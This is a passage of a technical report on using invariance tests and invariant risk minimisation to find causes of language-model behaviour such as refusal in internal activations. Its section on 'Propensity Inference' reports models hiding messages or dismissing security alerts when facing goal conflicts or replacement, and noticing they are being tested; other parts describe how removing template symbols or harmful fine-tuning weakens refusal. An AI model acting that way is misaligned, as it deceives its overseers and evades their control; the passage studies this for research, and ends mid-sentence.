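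If a predicate about the input passes the test, the environments appear to influence the behaviour only through that feature of the input. In the refusal example, an investigator could then predict the refusal rate for a new mix of harmful and harmless requests, but would not know how the network recognises harm. If a predicate about an internal state passes, this supports the more specific claim that the state carries the influence of the environments, although the state might still be a by-product of the real cause.

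Data on different languages show why the distinction matters. Aziz and colleagues tested three models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in each language. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text online and 43.9% in languages with little. The variable "the request is harmful" therefore fails the invariance test, because the refusal rate for harmful requests differs by 44 points between the two groups. The harmfulness score still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well in most of the languages with little text, but harmful requests scored lower in those languages than in languages with plenty of text.

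A lower score could explain the lower refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses exactly when the score exceeds 2, and that 90% of harmful requests exceed 2 in English but only 40% do in Swahili. Then "the score exceeds 2" passes the invariance test, while "the request is harmful" fails. An investigator could lower the threshold for Swahili until the probe agrees with human labels. Aziz and colleagues calibrate their classifier this way, which is sensible for detecting harmful requests. In an invariance test, however, this would turn the internal predicate back into one about the input, and the new predicate would fail, so the threshold should be the same in every environment.

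The real score is probably not the whole explanation. When Aziz and colleagues raised it artificially, the models refused more of the harmful requests but still answered some.

### Choosing environments

A useful environment changes how often the predicate is true without changing how behaviour depends on it. The main ways to create such environments for a language model have different risks.

- **Wording.** Paraphrases are easy to produce, but they may not change the behaviour enough to test anything.
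- **Language.** Translation can change the behaviour a great deal, but it also changes the model's competence and the accuracy of judges.
- **Persona.** A persona may include instructions about the behaviour itself. "You are a strict safety officer" could raise refusal at any level of judged harm.
- **Apparent setting.** A prompt can look like a test or like ordinary use. This is informative if the candidate is the model's belief about which of the two it is in.
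- **Training checkpoint.** Saved versions of a model from different points in training may differ in the mechanism under study.

*Against All Likelihood*, published in November 2026, suggests letting the model propose the environments. The investigator asks it which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer to a question, collects an answer under each, and asks what the answers have in common. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers share nothing, the model should decline to answer.

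*Against All Likelihood* is a sketch without experiments. It looks for answers that stay the same in every context (Y ⊥ E), whereas the test described here uses the invariance condition Y ⊥ E | Z, which allows the behaviour to change as long as a named variable accounts for the change. Its method of generating contexts could still help an investigator who has run out of ideas for environments. However, the paper warns that contexts from a single model are not independent sources, so they can't reveal errors that run through all of that model's training data.

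The investigator must measure the variables in the same way in every environment. Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to detect compliance in conversation, but in the settings with tools they checked whether the model had called the relevant function. Although both methods are reasonable, part of any difference between the settings could come from the change of method.

One quick check needs only overall rates. Suppose a predicate is true in a share p_A of cases in family A and p_B in family B. If it satisfies the condition, the behaviour has the same rate a in both families when the predicate is true, and the same rate b when it is false. The gap between the families is then

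(p_A − p_B) × (a − b).

In the refusal example, the gap in behaviour is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. Since a − b cannot exceed 1, the gap in behaviour cannot be larger than the gap in the predicate. A predicate whose frequency differs by 10 points between the families cannot explain a 48-point difference in refusal, so there is no need to run the full test.

### What the network's structure guarantees

When only the inputs vary, every environment runs the same network with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what each layer computes. A given prompt therefore has the same distribution of outputs in every environment. The assumption that no environment changes the equation for Y is a strong one for an economy, but it holds for a network with fixed weights if the equation includes the whole prompt. It can fail if the equation includes only a predicate, because other features of the prompt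 may affect the output by other routes.

What the noise term V represents depends on how the software chooses each word. If it always chooses the most probable next word, as in the tests by Aziz and colleagues, the prompt completely determines the output. V then consists of features of the prompt that the predicate leaves out, such as tone, and these may differ between families. Choosing words at random according to their probabilities adds noise that is independent of the family. The omitted features remain in V, so ten runs of one prompt are not ten independent cases.

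Different training checkpoints have different weights, so the equation for Y may change between them. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples in which the assistant accepted harmful requests. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but their internal judgement of harm hardly changed. If the environments are the versions before and after fine-tuning, this judgement fails the test, even if it caused refusal in the original model. If the probe still measures the same thing in both versions, the failure shows that training altered the steps that follow the judgement.

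The order of computation also rules out some causal directions. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a language model as a structural causal model and notes that activations at a later position in the text cannot cause those at an earlier position. Within one pass through the network, later layers also cannot affect earlier ones. An activation read before the first word of the answer therefore cannot be an effect of the answer, which excludes the reversed account E → Y → Z. A hidden common cause in an earlier layer is still possible.

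This protection ends when the model starts writing its answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so activations recorded halfway through a refusal may reflect the apology at its start.

### Three trivial passes

Some variables pass the test in almost any network, whatever the explanation of the behaviour.

Suppose Z consists of all the activations in one layer, at every position in the prompt. The rest of the network computes the output from these activations alone, so once we know them, the prompt family gives no further information about the output. Z therefore passes the test for every behaviour, including refusal and rhyming. This is an extreme case of Patel's result that the direct causes still pass after we add any variables that are not effects of Y. To guard against this, we can make Z a coarse predicate, a statement that is only true or false. Such a statement cannot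 encode the whole prompt, so it passes only if that one distinction accounts for the difference between environments.

A predicate can also be too coarse. If refusal rises steadily with judged harm, and family A contains more extreme requests, the requests labelled "harmful" will have a higher refusal rate in A. An investigator can divide the harm score into four or five levels and see whether the gap between families shrinks. With hundreds of levels, the candidate would begin to identify individual prompts.

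An activation that copies the output passes the test just as easily. Late activations are the most likely to do so, because the network must at some point turn its decision into words. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests were most distinct in layer 9 of one multilingual model. The change in activations that accompanied refusal kept growing after that layer, from a size of 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in layer 18, and its direction was almost unrelated to the one that separated harmful from harmless requests. A probe in layer 18 could therefore easily be detecting the refusal itself rather than the harmfulness of the request.

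As a safeguard, the investigator can measure the candidate before the output is formed, at an earlier layer and position. The end of the user's instruction is a better position than the end of the whole prompt, because Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt grouped requests by whether the model refused them. When they removed the fixed symbols that normally follow the instruction, refusal of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and by 15 to 17 percentage points in two other models. Much of the decision to refuse seems to depend on those symbols. Even an early measurement might reflect a plan to refuse, so the investigator should also look for cases in which the candidate and the behaviour do not match.

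Finally, a variable passes if it reveals the environment. Suppose a probe meant to detect judged harm actually responds to the prompt's language, giving 1 for every English prompt and 0 for every Swahili one. All the cases with Z = 1 then come from one environment, so there is nothing to compare. The test therefore needs overlap, meaning that each value of the candidate occurs in more than one environment, and often enough to estimate the refusal rate precisely. If only ten requests with Z = 1 come from family B and the model refuses nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%.

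Overlap may also depend on the layer. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, a probe identified the language of a prompt with 99.6% accuracy from layer 1, 40% from layer 11 and 96% from layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. The middle layers are therefore better suited to a test across languages, because they carry less information about the environment and come before most of the change that accompanies refusal.

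### When the measurement contains errors

In the refusal example, we have so far assumed a perfect reading of the model's judgement. Now suppose the reading is right 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both families and independent of whether the model refuses. As before, each family has 1,000 requests, and the model refuses 90% of those it judges harmful and 10% of the others.

| | Family A: refusals / requests | Family B: refusals / requests |
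|---|---|---|
| Judged harmful, measured as harmful | 648 / 720 | 162 / 180 |
| Judged harmless, measured as harmful | 2 / 20 | 8 / 80 |
| All measured as harmful | 650 / 740 = 87.8% | 170 / 260 = 65.4% |
| All measured as harmless | 90 / 260 = 34.6% | 90 / 740 = 12.2% |

The true cause now fails the test by 22 points in both bottom rows. Errors are equally common in the two families, but family B has many more harmless requests, so more of its requests are misread as harmful. These false positives make up 31% of the requests measured as harmful in B and only 3% in A. The family label therefore still helps to predict refusal, because it helps to predict which readings are wrong. After conditioning, it carries 0.043 bits of information about refusal, roughly a quarter of what it carried before.

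If the error rate is known, simple algebra can undo the damage. Let t be the number of refusals in family A in which the model judged the request harmful, and u the number in which it did not. The table gives

0.9t + 0.1u = 650

0.1t + 0.9u = 90,

so t = 720 and u = 20. The same calculation for the compliant answers gives 80 and 180. The corrected refusal rates are 720/800 = 90% and 20/200 = 10%, and family B gives the same rates.

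The correction depends heavily on the assumed error rate. An investigator who assumed the reading was right 95% of the time would get corrected rates of 89% and 75% for harmful requests, and might wrongly reject the cause. Assuming 85% would imply that 770 of the 740 refusals in family A followed a judgement of harm, which is impossible, but not every wrong assumption can be detected from the data in this way.

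People can label a sample of requests to estimate the error rate for a predicate about the input. Human labels are not enough for an internal predicate, because a disagreement between a probe and a label could come from an error in the probe or from the model misclassifying the request. One option is to compare two readings obtained by different methods, such as a probe and the model's own statement. If each is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, they disagree in 2e(1 − e) of cases. Disagreement in 18% of cases then implies an error rate of 10%.

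A simpler remedy with two readings is to keep only the cases where they agree. Among requests that both readings mark as harmful, the refusal rate is 89.8% in family A and 86.2% in family B, so the gap falls from 22 points to less than 4. This works only if the errors are independent, and a request with an unusual topic might mislead both methods.

Real errors are probably less uniform than this example assumes. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the internal measure of harmfulness in the Qwen2 model. It correctly classified 91.6% of the harmless requests that the model had refused, but only 54.6% of the harmful requests that the model had accepted. If error rates differ this much, a correction based on one overall rate would be wrong. The correction would need separate rates for each environment and perhaps for each behaviour.

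Correcting for measurement error can also make a proxy pass the test. In the earlier example, alarming words appeared in 90% of harmful requests and 20% of the others, and had no effect on refusal. Statistically, they are a noisy measurement of harm, so they would pass perfectly if an investigator corrected for "errors" at those rates. An investigator cannot tell from the counts alone whether a variable is a poor measurement of the true cause or a good measurement of a proxy, so evidence about the error rate has to come from outside the test.

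### A real design: what makes models misbehave

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) is the largest available study with a suitable design, though it was not meant to test the invariance condition. It measured how often language models take actions that their users or developers would not approve of, such as hiding a message or dismissing a security alert. The study collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios, and varied 12 features of each scenario wherever possible. In this report's terms, each combination of features is an environment.

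Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model that pursues goals of its own.

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people in the scenario want
- whether the model faces replacement or restriction
- whether people will review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
- whether its written reasoning is supposedly private

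The other six were instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or consult people, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning.

The researchers chose the value of each feature at random, independently of the others. This guarantees that no arrow points into the environment variable, and it lets them estimate the effect of each feature separately. They fitted

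log odds of misbehaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, c₁ to c₁₂ are their effects and b is a baseline for each model and scenario. An effect of 2:1 doubles the odds, which raises a rate of 33% to 50%, or a rate of 1% to about 2%.

Stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence had the largest effects. When stated goals or goal conflicts had a significant effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Whether misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not calculating consequences, but the prompts also made this feature less obvious than the others. For most models, strategic features accounted for 30% to 70% of what all the features together explained.

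Results differed between the scenarios behind these averages. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in two of the 11 scenarios and never in the other nine, so an investigator running an invariance test would have no misbehaviour to explain in those nine. The large effect of goal conflict on recent Claude models came mainly from a scenario in which a user tells the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Failing to send it counted as misbehaviour, but the models often asked the user for clarification first, which Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge may be benign. An investigator testing a predicate such as "the model is protecting its own goal" would need to classify requests for clarification separately.

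The researchers also examined whether models said, unprompted, that they might be in a test. A classifier found signs of such remarks in the written reasoning of 35% of 54,398 transcripts. The clear cases came from Claude models and were most common in the Claude 4.5 family. For these models, a goal conflict or a threat changed the odds of such a remark by at most a factor of two. The researchers were surprised that human review of the model's actions and the chance of success had effects of similar size.

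So the same features affect both misbehaviour and awareness of being tested. This raises the possibility that a goal conflict changes behaviour because it makes the scenario look artificial. To test this, let Z be "the model believes it is being tested" and let E be the presence or absence of a goal conflict. We can then compare misbehaviour between the two environments among cases with the same Z. If the difference disappears, the conflict may act through awareness. If it remains, and the measurement is good enough, the conflict also acts by another route. Järviniemi and colleagues considered modelling the effect of awareness on misbehaviour with all the features held constant, but their data gave no strong evidence about it.

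The overall rates suggest a partial answer for the email scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 53% of its runs, and the recent Claude models almost never misbehaved without a goal conflict. Since the design called for a conflict in 75% of runs, the rate with a conflict must have been about 70%. Doubling the odds of awareness can raise its frequency by at most 17 points, from 41% to 59%, so by the earlier inequality awareness could explain at most 17 of the 70 points. However, the factor of two is an average over scenarios, and the effect may have been larger in this one.

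A more serious limitation is that awareness is hard to measure. A model may suspect a test without writing it down, so some cases with Z = 0 would belong with Z = 1. As in the refusal example, this could leave a gap even if the whole effect went through awareness. The invariance test should also count only remarks made before the action, since later ones may be a response to it. The transcripts are public, so other researchers could check the timing.

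Tuning the scenarios could also have biased the study's results, and invariance tests carry the same risk. The first versions produced almost no misbehaviour, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. If they had tuned a scenario only with a threat present, removing the threat would probably have reduced misbehaviour by chance alone. They reduced this risk by trying changes on random combinations of features. Someone who searches for prompt families with different refusal rates should likewise choose the families on one sample and run the test on another.

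### Applications to activations

No published study appears to apply ICP itself to the activations of a language model, though several come close in different ways.

Rodríguez and colleagues come closest to testing the condition for a named predicate. They found that information about harm was easy to read from a model's activations both in conversation and during tool use. At the same reading of harm, however, models were less likely to refuse when using tools, where they refused only at considerably higher readings. The judgement of harm therefore fails the invariance condition across these two settings. Either the setting also affects refusal in some other way, or the same reading means different things in each setting. The second explanation is plausible because partly different groups of neurons contributed to the reading in each.

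Making readings from different settings comparable is difficult. For some of their analyses, Rodríguez and colleagues subtracted each setting's average activation before calculating a direction. This removes irrelevant differences between settings, but it would also remove a relevant one if the model represented all requests as less harmful when it had tools.

*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) used a different method of causal discovery, which also tests conditional independence and can combine datasets from different contexts. The study applied this method to internal activations recorded while a model answered a series of questions, and looked for effects of one step on the next. To limit chance findings, it repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets and kept only links that appeared in at least 70% of them. The aim was to map causal links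 among many internal variables, whereas ICP is used to find the causes of one behaviour.

Other work looks for parts of the activations that stay the same when a text is paraphrased. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) separates activations into a stable component and a remainder. Swapping the stable component between paraphrases hardly changed the model's predictions, but swapping it between texts with different meanings changed them substantially. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) breaks differences in meaning into a few directions. In seven model families, adding these directions moved predictions towards those for the new meaning.

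In both studies, "invariant" describes a variable that does not change with the wording, whereas in ICP it describes a stable relationship between a variable and the behaviour. If paraphrasing a request changes whether a model refuses it, a variable that is identical in both versions cannot explain the difference.

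## Learning a candidate variable instead of naming one

ICP selects among variables that an investigator has already named, and training a probe requires labelled examples of the concept. But a network's activations are thousands of unnamed numbers, and the cause of a behaviour may be a combination of them that nobody has thought of. Several methods therefore learn the variable from data by training for invariance. As in the paraphrase studies, "invariance" can mean either that the variable is stable or that its relationship to the behaviour is stable.

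### Two kinds of invariance

In the first sense, the variable's value does not depend on the environment (Z ⊥ E). The second sense is the invariance condition (Y ⊥ E | Z). Neither property implies the other. In the refusal example, suppose half the requests in each family begin with "please", and whether they do is unrelated to harm or refusal.

| Variable | Frequency in A and B | Refusal rate when present, in A and B |
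|---|---|---|
| The request begins with "please" | 50% and 50% | 74% and 26% |
| The model judges the request harmful | 80% and 20% | 90% and 90% |

"Please" is invariant only in the first sense, and the judgement of harm only in the second. No variable can be invariant in both senses if the behaviour differs between environments, because a variable that satisfies the invariance condition can account for that difference only if its own frequency also differs, as the earlier check on overall rates showed.

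Methods for adapting a model to new kinds of data often aim for the first sense. In domain-adversarial training, one network learns a representation of the input, a second learns to predict the environment from it, and the first is trained to make those predictions fail. With the two prompt families, this would tend to erase the judgement of harm, because that judgement helps predict the family. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object to such methods in *Invariant Risk Minimization* because a true cause may be more common in some environments than in others.

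*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) also mentions methods that make the representation's distribution the same across environments for cases with the same outcome, Z ⊥ E | Y. The judgement of harm fails this requirement too, since it is present in 97% of the refusals in family A and 69% in family B.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was an early attempt to learn a variable that is invariant in the second sense. It learns two functions, a representation Φ, which turns the input X into a candidate variable, and a predictor w, which predicts Y from Φ(X). Let Rₑ be the average prediction error in environment e. The objective has two levels:

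minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible predictor from Φ(X) in every environment separately.

The constraint rules out a representation such as the background of a photograph. Grass may be associated with cows in every country, but if the association is stronger in some countries than in others, no single predictor based on grass is best in all of them.

With squared error, the best prediction from Φ(X) is the average of Y among cases with the same Φ(X). One predictor can be best in every environment only if these averages are equal across environments, at least for values of Φ(X) that occur in more than one of them. IRM therefore requires equal conditional means but allows the rest of the distribution to change. When the behaviour is sorted into classes, the averages are the class probabilities, so with an unrestricted predictor IRM requires the full invariance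 condition, as *Against All Likelihood* notes.

Arjovsky and colleagues chose the weaker requirement deliberately. In their first example, X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. X₁ and the noise in Y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, while regressing Y on X₂ alone gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. IRM accepts X₁, the true cause. ICP's usual tests would reject it, because the errors in predicting Y from X₁ vary more in the second environment.

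The two-level problem is very hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. In the practical version, called IRMv1, Φ makes the prediction itself and w is only a number that multiplies it. The method minimises

Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (derivative of Rₑ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

If making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative there is not zero and the penalty is positive. λ weights the penalty relative to accuracy.

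"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested IRMv1 on images of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green. The task was to predict a label that was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that a random 25% of the labels were flipped. The colour matched the resulting label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A program that relied only on the digit could be right at most 75% of the time, so colour was the better guide during training.

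| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 had learned to mostly ignore colour, although nobody had told it that colour was the problem. It needed only the environment labels.

### Why the method disappointed

Part of this success came from how the researchers chose the settings. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the researchers had picked the IRMv1 settings that did best in a comparison that included the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings, IRMv1 still generally beat ordinary training. But when they chose the settings using only the training environments, as one would have to in practice,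 the resulting predictor had a larger test error than always predicting the midpoint between the two labels.

They also found a loophole in the penalty. They reduced the problem to two variables, the digit's class and the colour, each coded as +1 or −1 like the label. The digit now matches the label 90% of the time, and the colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In the test environment, the colour matches 10% of the time. The table gives the predictions when the digit's class is +1. When it is −1, the predictions have the opposite signs.

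| Method | Prediction if the colour agrees with the digit | Prediction if it disagrees | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM with an unrestricted predictor | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM with w as a single number | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The simplified version of IRM relies on colour even more than ordinary training does, yet its penalty is exactly zero. The derivative in the penalty is the average of (prediction − Y) × prediction. In the first training environment, the correct prediction, which is the average of Y, is 0.946 when colour and digit agree, which happens in 74% of cases, and 0.385 when they disagree. The model's predictions are about 0.010 too high in the first case and 0.090 too low in the second. These errors cancel in the derivative, since 0.74 × 0.956 × 0.010 and 0.26 × 0.294 × 0.090 are both about 0.007. They also cancel in the second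 environment. Adding training environments does not help if the colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in all of them.

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM can also fail when there are too few environments. In their model, some features have a fixed relationship with the outcome, and d other features have one that changes between environments. If everything is linear, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, it relies on the changing features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the correct one.

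For example, suppose two prompt families have the same refusal rate, and a network's activations contain two cues that do not cause refusal. In family A, the first cue averages +2 for refused requests and −2 for the others, while the second averages +1 and −1. In family B, these averages are swapped between the cues. The noise in each cue is independent and equally large in both families. Neither cue is invariant alone, and the pair isn't either, because the best weighting differs between the families. But the sum of the cues averages +3 and −3 in both families, so it passes the invariance test. In a third family, both cues might reverse sign, and higher sums would then go with fewer refusals.

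This danger comes from learning the variable, and a better penalty would not remove it. A search over named variables would reject each cue and the pair, and would test the sum only if someone had proposed it. A learned representation can use any combination, and activations with thousands of dimensions allow very many. Anyone who learns a candidate this way should test it on prompt families not used to learn it.

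The results are worse without linearity. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some predictors almost satisfy the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the correct one in training, but revert to the ordinary solution in environments different enough from the training ones. The accuracy of such a predictor falls to almost zero if the changing features reverse their relationship with the outcome. Kamath and colleagues explain that the construction uses environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise them.

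Even the full version of IRM can select a poor predictor, because it picks the invariant predictor with the lowest training error. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two variables, each of which has an invariant relationship with Y on its own but not when combined with the other. The one that predicts Y better in training can predict it worse in new environments. ICP would report no cause here because the two sets that pass its test share no variable, whereas IRM always returns a predictor.

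Sampling error is another problem. Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in three training environments by at most half a percentage point, as chance might in a finite sample, and the exact constraint then allowed only the prediction of zero. ICP avoids this because its tests allow for chance differences. IRMv1 can tolerate them too, but only if λ is neither too small nor too large, and there is no established way to choose λ.

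These problems also showed up in practice. According to Kamath and colleagues, IRM co-inventors Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training with current models and data augmentation generalised to new environments as well as the best specialised methods. Looking back in *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz says there is limited evidence that IRM improves on ordinary training. He blames the difficult optimisation and the small amount of information in labels, which reveal little about how a classifier reached its answer. He hopes that a language model's written reasoning will reveal more, if it is faithful.

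### What later work repaired

Some successors to IRM require more than equal means, for example by penalising differences in error between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their own negative results extend to these methods. Kamath and colleagues did find a favourable case for the full version of IRM, in which the inputs and outcomes take finitely many values and the environments vary smoothly enough with some underlying quantity. Almost any two environments are then enough to find the predictors that are invariant in every environment. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) addresses the nonlinear case, which the main guarantee for IRM does not cover.

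Yihong Gu, Cong Fang, Peter Bühlmann and Jianqing Fan closed the loophole in the penalty in 2024 with a method they call neural adversarial invariance learning. One network, g, selects some of the variables and predicts Y from them. In each environment, a second network, f, sees the same variables and looks for a pattern in the errors of the first. The penalty for an environment is the largest value that f can achieve for the average of

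(Y − g) × f − f²/2.

The best choice of f is the average remaining error at each value of the selected variables, and the penalty is then half the mean square of that average. The penalty is zero only if g gives the correct conditional mean everywhere in that environment. In the coloured-digit example, f would learn that the predictions are too low when colour and digit disagree, so the errors could no longer cancel.

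The method also rejects the sum of the two cues. If g uses both cues, f receives them as separate inputs, and the best fit puts more weight on the first for family A and more on the second for family B. The method can do this because it works with individual variables, as ICP does, so it still needs a list of meaningful candidates, which activations do not provide.

### Concepts that switch the behaviour

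*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) tries to learn meaningful variables from activations without labels for those variables. The investigator supplies only prompts and the class of behaviour that each one produces. In the running example, a model reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually says yes for lawyers and no for painters. For occupations in between, such as accountants, it says yes more often for men. This gives four classes of behaviour, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

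Their first assumption is that the behaviour is independent of the input, X, given the concepts:

Y ⊥ X | Z.

This is a very strong form of the second kind of invariance, because it treats every prompt as a separate environment. If it holds, and an environment affects the behaviour only through the prompt, then Z satisfies the invariance condition for any choice of prompt families. A further assumption is that the concepts affect the log odds of the classes linearly.

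A copy of the behaviour would satisfy Y ⊥ X | Z, so a second assumption is necessary. For every concept, there must be two classes of behaviour such that changing that concept turns the first class into the second for at least some inputs, and changing any other single concept never does. In the salary example, gender separates the two middle classes, and occupation separates lawyers from accountants of either gender.

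The method adds a small layer, τ, that compresses the model's final-layer activations into a few numbers, ẑ. Training has two goals. The first is to predict the class of behaviour from ẑ with a linear rule. The second concerns each pair of classes, k and l, and is to make

‖ẑ(input from l) − ẑ(input from k) − δₖₗ‖²

as small as possible for the best-matching pair of inputs, where δₖₗ is a learned list of numbers with only one non-zero entry. The method uses the best match because most lawyers and accountants in the data differ in more than occupation. The δs must also cover all the dimensions of ẑ, so that no dimension goes unused.

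Goyal and colleagues prove that, under the linear assumption, the first goal recovers the true concepts up to an affine transformation, so the two learned numbers might be different mixtures of gender and occupation. Adding the second goal rules out such mixtures, because a change in gender alone would alter both numbers, and a δ with one non-zero entry could not describe that change. The order and scale of the concepts remain unknown, so a person still has to work out what each learned number represents.

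In tests on artificial data with two or three known concepts, the method scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on disentanglement, which measures whether each learned number captures only one concept. Two baselines without the second goal scored between 0 and 0.54, although their representations contained nearly all the relevant information.

A second test used real biographies and activations from Llama-3.1-8B. It included a comparison with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

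| Method | Disentanglement | Information about the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the input | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Reconstructing the input and predicting behaviour | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Sparse autoencoder, two most predictive features | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Goyal and colleagues' method | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The comparison slightly favours the new method, since nobody trains sparse autoencoders to predict a particular behaviour. But even when the researchers used the true concepts to pick the best features, the autoencoders reached only 0.76. The simulated behaviour is a more important limitation. Goyal and colleagues generated the answers from gender and occupation, so both assumptions held by design. The test shows that the method can find such concepts in real activations if they determine the behaviour, but not that the behaviour of real models has this structure.

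To study refusal, a real behaviour, they gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests, harmless ones, and requests that only sound harmful, then sorted the prompts into three classes by the model's probability of refusing. The method learned two numbers for each prompt without being told which kind of request it was. On a plot of these numbers, the three kinds of request differed along the axes, whereas a baseline without the second goal mixed the two dimensions. The researchers interpret the first dimension as harmfulness and the second as topic.

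This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The training pushes differences between classes onto single axes, so finding them there does not confirm the assumption. The three kinds of request also came from different collections, so a dimension could reflect differences in style between those collections. And because the method uses the final layer and is trained to predict refusal, its numbers may partly describe the model's decision to refuse rather than the causes of that decision. One test would be to collect new prompt families and check whether a prompt's family still helps predict refusal among prompts with similar values of both numbers.

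### Paraphrases as environments

Another way to learn variables without naming them is to use paraphrases. The wording is the environment, E, and the aim is to find parts of the activations, Z, that change with meaning but not with wording. Among texts with the same meaning, these parts satisfy the first kind of invariance, Z ⊥ E.

For *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong built 1,400 groups of sentences, each with an original sentence, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For "What is the official language of France?", one change of meaning asks about the currency instead. They recorded how the activations moved from the original to each variant and looked for directions v with a high ratio of

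variance along v when the meaning changes / variance along v when only the wording changes.

A direction with variances of 4 and 0.1 scores 40, while one with variances of 9 and 9 scores 1, even though it varies more. The highest-scoring directions form the invariant subspace for that group.

They then replaced this part of one sentence's activations with the same part from another sentence and let the model continue. They measured how much its next-word probabilities changed using the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. Across nine models, the divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it had a different meaning but came from the same group, and about 0.98 when it came from another group.

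The large effects show that this part of the activations influences the output. The contrast with paraphrases is less informative than it looks, because the method selects directions along which the activations hardly differ between paraphrases. Swapping those components between paraphrases therefore changes the activations only slightly, and we should expect a small effect whatever the directions represent.

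Another result concerns the second kind of invariance. When the researchers kept the invariant part fixed and swapped the remainder between paraphrases, the next-word probabilities still shifted noticeably. Wording therefore affects the output through the remainder. The invariant part is invariant in the first sense, but it fails the invariance condition as a candidate variable for next-word probabilities. It might still pass for a coarser behaviour such as refusal, which small shifts in probability may not change.

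*Invariant Atoms*, by Ahtesham and Zhong, looks for individual directions inside such subspaces. It learns 256 directions, called atoms, for each model. Training rewards the atoms for reconstructing changes in meaning, using at most 32 atoms per change, and penalises them for responding to paraphrases. The paraphrases came in eight styles, such as formal, casual and passive, and the changes in meaning included negation and swapping entities.

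With the penalty, the atoms' response to a change of meaning was 1.05 to 2.05 times their response to a paraphrase, depending on the model, on variants not seen in training. Without the penalty, the ratio was between 0.58 and 1.02, so reconstructing meaning was not enough to make the atoms ignore wording. With the penalty, the ratio also stayed above 1 for paraphrase styles left out of training. This matters because a representation that ignores only familiar paraphrases would be weak evidence that it captures meaning.

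Ahtesham and Zhong's interventions had better controls. They took 500 pairs of sentences with different meanings and subtracted the active atoms from the second sentence's activations, which should make the model treat it more like the first. This removed a median of 7% to 29% of the KL divergence between the two sentences' predictions, depending on the model. Adding the atoms to the first sentence moved its predictions towards the second's by 8% to 28%. Making changes of the same size along inactive atoms or shuffling the atoms' strengths had almost no effect. The effects therefore depend on the particular directions and not just on disturbing the network, though most of the difference between the two sentences' predictions remained.

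The atoms are also only partly reproducible. The researchers trained each model's atoms five times from the same starting point and matched them across runs. Only 24% to 47% of the matched atoms pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The researchers do not claim that the set is unique, which matters if one wants to treat a single atom as a variable with its own meaning.

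Neither study was about a particular behaviour such as refusal, and neither tested whether a learned variable accounts for differences in behaviour between environments. An investigator could use the studies' directions as candidates in such a test, unless paraphrasing itself causes the difference in behaviour.

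## Testing beliefs as the common source of many responses

So far the invariance condition has tested one behaviour against one candidate variable. A belief should account for many behaviours. For example, a model that believes a patient is ill should give consistent answers to different questions about that patient. If one belief causes all the answers, holding it fixed should make them independent of one another and of how each question is framed.

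### Independence given an unobserved variable

Suppose a model believes that half the patients in a group are ill and the other half are not. When it believes a patient is ill, it recommends a test 90% of the time and accepts a bet on illness 80% of the time. Otherwise it does so 10% and 20% of the time. Each answer is then "yes" for half of all patients. If the answers were unrelated, both would be "yes" for 25% of patients, but the actual figure is

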